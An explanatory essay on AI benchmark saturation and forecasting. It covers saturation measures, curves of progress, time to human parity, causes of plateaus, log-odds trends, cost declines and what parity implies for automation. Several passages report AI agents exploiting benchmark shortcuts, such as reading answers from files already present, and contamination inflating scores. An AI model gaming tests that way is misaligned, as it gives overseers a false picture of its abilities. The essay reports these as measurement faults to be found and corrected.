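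On the Open ASR Leaderboard for speech recognition, the index depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the number of test words or the square root of that number. In March 2026, the first- and third-place systems had error rates of 5.42% and 5.52%. The test sets contain at least a million words, a rough estimate based on their length. For this gap, the index is 0.99 with the square root and practically zero with the full million. The full count overstates the precision because errors cluster by speaker and recording, but taking the square root reduces a million words to an effective sample of only a thousand. Resampling whole recordings would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

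### What goes with saturation in language tests

Most of the 60 benchmarks come from the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and each of these had to appear in at least five reports to be included. Twenty-nine of the 60 have high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. Saturation often comes early: 43% of the benchmarks released within the past two years were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

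Age and test size had the most consistent relationship with saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. The effect of age is modest, and the simple comparison between age groups is not statistically significant. The effect of size partly results from the formula, because a larger n raises R and lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. If MATH-500 had 8,000 problems and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.71. The finding is still valid because a longer test can detect smaller differences, but it provides little evidence about whether longer tests are harder to master.

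Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit. It also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and free-answer tests, and this result is stronger because the two groups had 28 and 31 benchmarks. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

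### Progress on 3,765 benchmarks

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses results for 2,447 computer vision benchmarks and 1,318 language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that tracked the best published scores. Many of these benchmarks never caught on; only 51% had results from three or more points in time, and a few datasets attracted most of the research.

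To compare the shapes of progress, the researchers kept only records with at least five successive best scores over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, or 17% of the total. Some use several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves, which software sorted into three groups:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
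| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

ImageNet is an example of steady growth, and UCF101, a test of recognising actions in video, is an example of an early plateau. Curves in the third group flattened and later rose sharply. They make up a large minority of the curves that were flat at some stage, so a plateau does not always mean that progress has ended.

Ott and colleagues measured each score against the best result on record, which may be far below the best possible one, so the 35% is not a count of saturated benchmarks. A benchmark that went from 60% to 62% and stopped can have the same curve as one that went from 60% to 99%. They also checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website contained about a third of all record-setting results, so some plateaus may only be gaps in the data.

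### Time from release to human level

A chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is probably the best-known evidence that machines reach human level on benchmarks faster than they used to. It shows machine scores rising to human level on handwritten digits (MNIST), Switchboard, ImageNet and several newer language tests. Kiela and colleagues concluded that machines once took decades to surpass people and now took just a few years. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) extends the chart to 2023 and gives the benchmarks broader names, such as "speech recognition" for Switchboard and "image recognition" for ImageNet.

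Contextual AI's *Plotting progress in AI*, a post by Kiela and three colleagues, explains how they put all the benchmarks on one scale:

plotted score = (machine score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best machine result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and crosses zero at the human score.

Benchmarks differ in how they measure human performance. ImageNet's human score came from one practised annotator. For some tasks in the language benchmark *SuperGLUE* (2019), five trained crowd workers answered each question, and their majority vote became the human answer. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a typical voter, so the two human scores represent different levels of skill.

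On Switchboard, a speech recognition test from 2000, the date of human parity shifts by years depending on which estimate of human error is used. When scored against the uncorrected transcripts, machines beat Microsoft's estimate in 2016 and IBM's in 2020, but as of 2021 they had not reached the older estimate of 4%.

The dates for other benchmarks are also imprecise. In a 2026 blog post, Ghosh estimates that saturation took roughly 14 years for MNIST, three for ImageNet and 1.2 for the language benchmark GLUE. But the ImageNet contest began in 2010, and AI Index (2019) dates the first superhuman score to 2015, five years later. Ghosh also says SuperGLUE took slightly longer than GLUE, whereas Contextual AI reports that it was saturated even faster.

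Benchmarks also differ in how well machines score at the start. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first machines score 40% on one and 80% on the other. A gain of five points moves the first line from −1 to −0.9 and the second from −1 to −0.5. A benchmark released when machines are already strong can therefore produce a steep line without any faster progress. Kiela and colleagues also plotted only popular benchmarks, leaving out the many that researchers ignored.

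Even allowing for these objections, the benchmarks of the late 2010s saturated faster than the oldest ones, because no reasonable choice of human baseline would reduce Switchboard's 16 years or more to two. The evidence that saturation kept accelerating after that is weaker. Ghosh gives about four years for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge released after GLUE and SuperGLUE.

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without a human baseline. It combines simulated tests of systems that turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. A benchmark is saturated when the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the benchmark's tasks.

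| Benchmark | Released | Months until saturated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | June 2023 | At most 12 |
| SimplerEnv, Google Robot tasks | May 2024 | 7 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | May 2024 | 21 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, tidy scenes | June 2025 | 0 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | June 2025 | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | Not yet saturated |

These times do not get steadily shorter, although the best systems have improved much faster since June 2026. New benchmarks have also become harder, so how long one lasts depends on how fast systems improve and how fast benchmarks get harder. The zero shows the problem with starting points, because the system that saturated the tidy scenes came out two months before the benchmark did.

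### Why scores stop rising

Ott and colleagues say that benchmark scores can plateau because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, technical progress has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. A score near the ceiling needs further explanation, because it can result from good systems, bad labels or leaked answers. A short test can also make different systems look equal, whether their scores are high or low.

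| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Machines have mastered the task | Experts find few real mistakes, and scores stay high on new items of the same kind |
| Wrong labels | Correcting the labels removes many of the best systems' errors or changes their order |
| Too few items | The uncertainty exceeds the gaps, and adding similar items separates the systems |
| Contamination | Scores drop on new items that people find equally hard, or systems reproduce mistakes in the answer key |
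| Researchers have moved on | Few new results appear, and current systems score higher when someone runs them |
| Methods have stalled | People or specialised systems do clearly better, and a new approach later raises the score |

Human scores are essential to the test for contamination because they can show whether the new items are simply harder. Trained labellers provided this check for ImageNet's second test set.

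ImageNet's later plateau probably had several causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points in 2022. Vanessa Parli of Stanford concluded that there was hardly any improvement left to make. Relabelling supports her conclusion for the official score, because it showed that many of the best networks' apparent errors were acceptable answers. The networks still made some obvious mistakes, however, so relabelling does not show that they had mastered the task. Researchers may also have turned to other problems, and one year of little progress is not enough evidence to rule that out.

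Wrong answer keys and contamination can occur together. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's reasons for no longer using SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark: some of the automatic checks rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly depended on whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Faulty checks lower scores while contamination raises them, so both problems could go unnoticed if the total stays the same.

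A plateau caused by stalled methods is the hardest kind to recognise while it lasts. On RoboTwin's randomised scenes, the best average score stayed at 46% for over a year, then rose to 76% between August and October 2026. The plateau could have been mistaken for the benchmark's ceiling, and knowing that some tasks remained unsolved was not enough to predict when scores would rise.

### What researchers can measure after accuracy saturates

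CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research by running its code. Some questions are about figures, so agents need vision as well as language. When the benchmark launched in 2024, the best agent solved 22% of the hardest version, according to AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*. The organisers later announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 came close to the maximum score with a better scaffold (the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools), once they had fixed a few grading errors.

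Most benchmarks are retired once they are saturated. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead used successful agents to find faults in a saturated benchmark of 45 tasks. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answers in the key, and shortcuts in 20, such as reading the result from a file already in the folder. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. After corrections and additions, the benchmark had 39 tasks. One agent solved all of them and several others missed only one, so accuracy still could not distinguish the top agents.

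To see whether the ability carried over to other data, the researchers tested 12 agents on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original test did not cover. Two agents solved them all, and the lowest score was 84%. This is good evidence that performance does not collapse in unfamiliar fields, but 19 tasks are too few to reliably detect a smaller drop. An agent that gets 17 right has a 95% interval from 69% to 97%. The researchers also removed five tasks after examining agents' failures, which was reasonable if the tasks were faulty but tends to raise scores.

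Other measurements still separated the agents:

- **Cost:** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but the first cost about 60% less.
- **Scaffold:** GPT-5.4 on a medium setting scored 94.9% with one scaffold and 51.3% with another.
- **Kinds of failure:** Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, yet the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Repeated runs of five agents suggested that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. They succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. They were also no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so a user could not have relied on their stated confidence to decide which results to check.

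A model can also score high without good vision. In the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 looked at a rendered figure to get its answer in only 3% of runs with one scaffold, compared with 31% with another. Often it could take the answer from the program's text output instead. That is a sensible way to do the task, but it makes the total score a poor measure of how well the model reads figures.

Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long on average. The true difference may be larger, because five of these sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with an agent did. The experiment measured only speed, because there were no verified answers for these papers. The participants were also data scientists who study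 such agents, so they may not be typical users.

A stricter scoring rule can also make a saturated test informative again without new questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored between 95.6% and 97.8% on a single try, which gives a saturation index of 0.84. When the measure was 16 right answers out of 16, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. If each of the 136 groups of questions counts as one item, the index falls to 0.48, even though there are only a quarter as many items.

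## What saturated perception benchmarks tell a forecaster

When the best scores on a benchmark level off, a forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone whether the systems have stopped improving. Wrong labels and the maximum possible score can both flatten the curve while the systems keep getting better. In a 2021 forecasting contest, the forecasts for two vision benchmarks were off by a few points, one too high and the other too low, while the forecast for mathematics was far too low. Parity on a perception benchmark is weak evidence that machines will soon take over a job. Flaws in a benchmark, though, give little reason to think that progress on it was illusory.

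### How wrong labels bend a trend

Suppose the best system's true error halves every year, and 2% of a benchmark's labels are wrong. A correct answer to a mislabelled item counts as an error, so the measured error is about two percentage points higher than the true error.

| Year | True error | Measured error | Fall in measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 45% |
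| 3 | 5% | 7% | 42% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 36% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 3.25% | 28% |

Progress seems to slow down, although the systems keep improving at the same rate. A forecaster who knows about the two points of label error can subtract them and recover the halving, but the correction has to be accurate. Subtracting three points instead of two leaves errors of 19%, 9%, 4%, 1.5% and 0.25%, so progress seems to accelerate sharply. A small mistake about the labels matters more as scores approach the ceiling.

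On Switchboard, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% in 2016 and IBM's had 4.3% in 2021, a reduction of about a quarter. Later corrections to the transcripts and scoring lowered IBM's error rate by 2.3 points. If the same faults had also added 2.3 points to Microsoft's error rate, the real reduction was from 3.5% to 2.0%, or more than 40%. This is a rough estimate, because nobody rescored Microsoft's system and the faults may have affected it differently.

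### S-curves and log-odds

Even a benchmark with perfect labels flattens near the top, because no system can score more than 100%. Scores tend to follow an S-curve: they rise slowly while the benchmark is too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the end. Forecasters can straighten this curve by converting each score p to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

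log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. A system that starts at log-odds of −3 and gains one unit a year scores 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in successive years. Its score rises 7 points in the first year, 23 in each of the middle two and 7 in the last, even though its log-odds rise steadily.

People who think in percentage points tend to underestimate early progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20. The same applies at the top of the scale, where a rise from 96% to 98% is also 0.71.

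The choice of scale can greatly change a forecast, as the ImageNet contest shows. The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 6.7% in 2014. A straight line through these two error rates reaches zero in 2015 and an impossible −9% in 2017. A straight line through the log-odds of a correct answer gives errors of 4.5% for 2015 and 2.0% for 2017, and the actual winning errors were 3.57% and 2.25%. However, finding a method that fits past results is easier than choosing one in advance, and the log-odds may not keep rising in a straight line.

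Log-odds do not correct for wrong labels either. In the example with 2% wrong labels, the measured scores gain 0.73 units in the first year and only 0.34 in the last. If c is the best score that the labels allow, here 98%, a forecaster can use

ln(p / (c − p))

The yearly gains are then 0.81, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.71, almost the same as for the true scores.

A sudden jump can also look larger on one scale than on another, so it helps to try several. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse to measure the jump made by AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. On all three scales, the jump equalled no more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. But that rate was uncertain because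 it came from only two years of contest results.

### How far beyond people a system is

A score near the ceiling cannot show how much better than people a machine is. If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong and people score 95%, their true error rate is about 2%. A machine with a tenth of that error rate would score 96.8%, and one with a hundredth would score 96.98%. On 1,000 test items, the two machines would differ by about two answers, which could easily be luck.

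Harder conditions leave more room to measure the difference between machines and people. In the Hamburg speech experiment, the best recogniser was only three points more accurate than the listeners in quiet, but more than nine points more accurate in noise. Researchers could keep raising the noise until the machine makes as many errors as people make with less noise, then report the difference between the two noise levels in decibels. NIST does something comparable for faces when it allows only one false match in a million instead of one in a hundred.

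A speech recognition system that outperforms people in noise may not outperform them on accents or children's voices, so the size of its lead depends on how the task is made harder.

### Forecasts of speech and vision

In May and June 2016, a few months before Microsoft announced parity on Switchboard, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 people (21%) replied. One milestone was transcribing speech "with a variety of accents in a noisy environment" as well as a typical person. The 33 researchers who received this question gave a median answer of 7.8 years, or early 2024.

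The forecast looks about right for speech in noise. OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo, released in late 2024, was clearly more accurate in noise than the Hamburg listeners. Careful human transcribers still beat the same model on American religious radio, but the milestone requires only a typical person's accuracy.

Accents are harder to judge because the large tests of accented speech have no human baseline. The milestone also does not specify which accents count or how loud the noise has to be. Anyone betting on it in 2016 would have needed to settle these points first.

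One milestone can't prove a median date wrong, since the researchers gave even odds that the milestone would take longer. Grace and colleagues also found that the answers depended on how they phrased the question. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The two phrasings produced different forecasts, though they should have produced the same one.

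In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a forecasting contest that was much easier to score. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best result on each of four benchmarks on 30 June 2022 and in the three following years. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. The first year's results were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference, points | Difference, log-odds |
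|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (small photographs altered to fool the network) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| MMLU (questions on specialist subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |

The forecasters' 90% intervals contained both vision results but neither of the other two, probably because vision had a longer record of steady gains to extrapolate from. When the forecasters made their predictions, few models had been tested on MATH, and the best had scored 6.9%. The timing was also unlucky, because the 50.3% result on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due.

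The adversarial test shows why one saturated benchmark is a poor guide to a related ability. The best networks already recognised more than 99% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but they did far worse on photographs slightly altered to fool them. Their accuracy on these also improved more slowly than the forecasters expected.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

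Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most but still far too low on two benchmarks. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 23% on a programming benchmark. Models reached 94% on FrontierMath by September and 53% on the programming benchmark a year early.

Applying the same correction to perception would require further evidence. The benchmarks in Todd's review test mathematics and programming, where models gain a lot from longer reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam*, longer reasoning greatly raised scores on mathematical and symbolic questions but barely helped with pictures.

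### Crossing the human range

A forecaster may also want to know how long machines take to go from weak to strong human performance, because slower progress gives people more time to prepare. AI Impacts (2020) found that draughts programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and StarCraft programs about 20 years from beginner to high professional level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image recognition took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, after taking more than 14 years to reach the untrained level.

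The three-year figure depends on whose scores set the ends of the human range. AI Impacts set the lower end by having its researchers and a few friends take the ImageNet test. The five participants scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. They had no time limit, so how long they spent on each image depended on their patience. For the upper end, AI Impacts used the annotator with the 5.1% error rate, and acknowledged that nobody knew how well highly talented and trained people could do.

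Measured in log-odds, the contest's winning entries gained about 0.42 units a year between 2010 and 2014. The distance from 81% to 94.9% is 1.47 units, which takes 3.5 years at that rate, close to AI Impacts' answer. The result is sensitive to the choice of lower end. The crossing takes 4.4 years if the weakest of the five people marks the lower end and two years if the strongest does.

The choice of expert matters even more. In the later ImageNet experiment, five people trained for months, and the most accurate of them stayed ahead of machines until about 2022. If that person sets the top of the human range, machines took ten years to cross it instead of three, although the scoring rules had changed by then.

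Many tasks have no data for the lower end of the human range. The forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that researchers sometimes test programs only against experts, which makes it difficult to say when a program passed beginners or average people. The range also depends on what people practise. Few people learn to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, while draughts has had serious players for centuries. Programs may therefore have crossed the human range quickly on ImageNet partly because people had spent so little time getting good at the task.

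### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Since each benchmark covers only part of the range of ability, researchers can extend a trend by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model m scores on a benchmark b according to

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

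C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. Under this equation, the log-odds of each benchmark's score rise linearly with capability, so scores follow the same S-curve as before, with capability in place of time.

Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a hard one with a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 2:

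| Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| 3.5 | 99.3% | 73.1% |
| 4.5 | 99.9% | 95.3% |

The two strongest models score almost the same on the easy benchmark but 22 points apart on the hard one. A forecaster can also compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both, because their scores show how the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks because it would have provided too few links between benchmarks.

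The best models gained an estimated 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Progress was nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and a forecaster who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. However, the test for such changes of pace wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data where progress was steady.

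Combining benchmarks does not remove their ceilings. The equation assumes every score can approach 100%, so if wrong labels cap a benchmark at 98%, the equation treats the missing two points as a lack of capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain because most models still score close to zero on them.

One number cannot show which tasks a model is good or bad at, and this is the bigger problem for perception. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than their overall capability predicted and several Claude models did worse. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. The 38 benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model could rise on the joint scale without improving at perception.

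A joint scale built only from vision tests would be more useful for forecasting vision. Speech recognition has suitable data too, since every system on the Open ASR Leaderboard is scored on the same eight tests. But word error rates would need a different curve because they can exceed 100%.

### The falling cost of a fixed score

Another way around a benchmark's ceiling is to pick a score well below it and track how much it costs to reach. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. It fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

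The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

This matters for predicting when machines will undercut people. Suppose a machine can already do a task accurately enough but costs $1 an item, while a person charges 10 cents. The machine would become cheaper than the person in about 11 months if its cost fell 13-fold a year, or in 18 months if it fell 4.7-fold a year. A chart of accuracy would not show this change.

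Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In a second study, the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

The five benchmarks that Roodman and Bye used cover mathematics, science and games, so their rate may not apply to perception. In 2022, Microsoft's commercial speech recogniser already cost about a fortieth as much as a human service with a similar error rate. With a gap that large, a further fall in price is unlikely to decide whether customers switch.

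Two readers raised good objections in the comments on Roodman and Bye's article. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising customers. Another reader, Mira, argued that the price of a finished piece of work also covers retries and paying a person to approve the result, and expected this price to fall much more slowly. In medical imaging, that person is a radiologist.

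### From parity to automation

A forecast that machines will soon do a job because they have reached human parity on a benchmark depends on several premises, any of which could be false.

The machine has to match people who do the job, under their usual working conditions. Microsoft's comparison with working transcribers meets this requirement fairly well, but CheXNet's does not, because the radiologists had no patient histories or earlier X-rays.

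The test items also have to resemble the cases the system will be used on. The pneumonia network that learned to use the hospital as a cue did well on new X-rays from the same hospitals but much worse on X-rays from Indiana, so a buyer in Indiana would have learned little from its original score.

A machine with a perfect benchmark score can replace a worker only if the benchmark covers most of what the worker does. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong partly because reading images is only one of their duties. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Most perception benchmarks test easily checked tasks, because each item needs a reference label. But the evidence for the chasm comes from the researchers' first experiments,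 in which AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. Those results make a similar gap plausible in jobs like radiology, but the experiments did not test for it there.

Finally, employers have to adopt the machine. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They note that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In the Swedish mammography trial, software cut the reading by 44%, but a radiologist still read every image. Kapoor and colleagues don't consider such obstacles permanent and want to find out which ones institutions could safely remove, so a forecaster should expect delays of very different lengths in different professions.

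If each of these four premises has an 80% chance of holding within five years, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. They are probably not independent, because a cheap and accurate machine gives employers a reason to change their procedures. That would make the true figure higher, but a forecaster who is fairly confident of each premise should still be much less confident of the conclusion.

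Todd's review supports the distinction between capability and effect. Most forecasters underestimated the technology but expected no large impact on GDP or employment by now, and Todd considers them right about the impact. They also underestimated how much AI would be used: most expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Slow adoption is therefore a poor reason to ignore a parity claim altogether.

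A saturated benchmark best predicts practical use when the benchmark task is nearly the whole job and mistakes do little harm. Someone who wants a rough transcript of a clear phone call can use a machine today, without changing an institution's procedures or waiting for regulatory approval. The same error rate justifies much less confidence when the transcript will be used as evidence in court.

### From flaws to illusory progress

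The opposite inference, that progress on a benchmark was not real because the benchmark was flawed, holds only if the flaws raised scores by enough to explain the improvement. The premise is often correct, since almost every perception benchmark has turned out to have flaws.

Other benchmark faults made the machines look worse than they were. Reviewing ImageNet's labels and correcting Switchboard's transcripts both improved the machines' scores.

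A comparison with people can also be wrong even when the progress is real. Machines beat people on the automatic score for captions, although readers preferred the captions people had written. The same readers rated the best machine's captions above the weakest machine's, so the systems had improved even though the announcements of parity were premature.

Progress on a benchmark is illusory when a system's score depends on something that will be absent in use. The pneumonia network that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from is an example, and speech recognisers that reproduce errors in the reference transcripts may be another. Without new test data, a forecaster can't distinguish such a system from one that has mastered the task.

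The best check on whether benchmark gains are real is to run both old and new systems on fresh items and compare the gains. ImageNet passed this check. Accuracy was lower on a second test set, but the gains systems had made on the original images carried over in full. The trend in the scores was therefore reliable, even though their level was misleading. A forecaster who discarded ImageNet because of the lower scores would have missed years of real improvement.

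Moving the date of parity later is therefore often better than dismissing the claim. On ImageNet, seven years passed between Microsoft's announcement in 2015 and convincing evidence of a superhuman score. On telephone speech, a machine took five years to match IBM's best transcriber on the harder half of the test. For faces, an algorithm matched forensic examiners about three years after the first superhuman score on web photographs. These delays are not a reliable rule, because they come only from cases where the machines did catch up, and systems now improve faster on many tasks.
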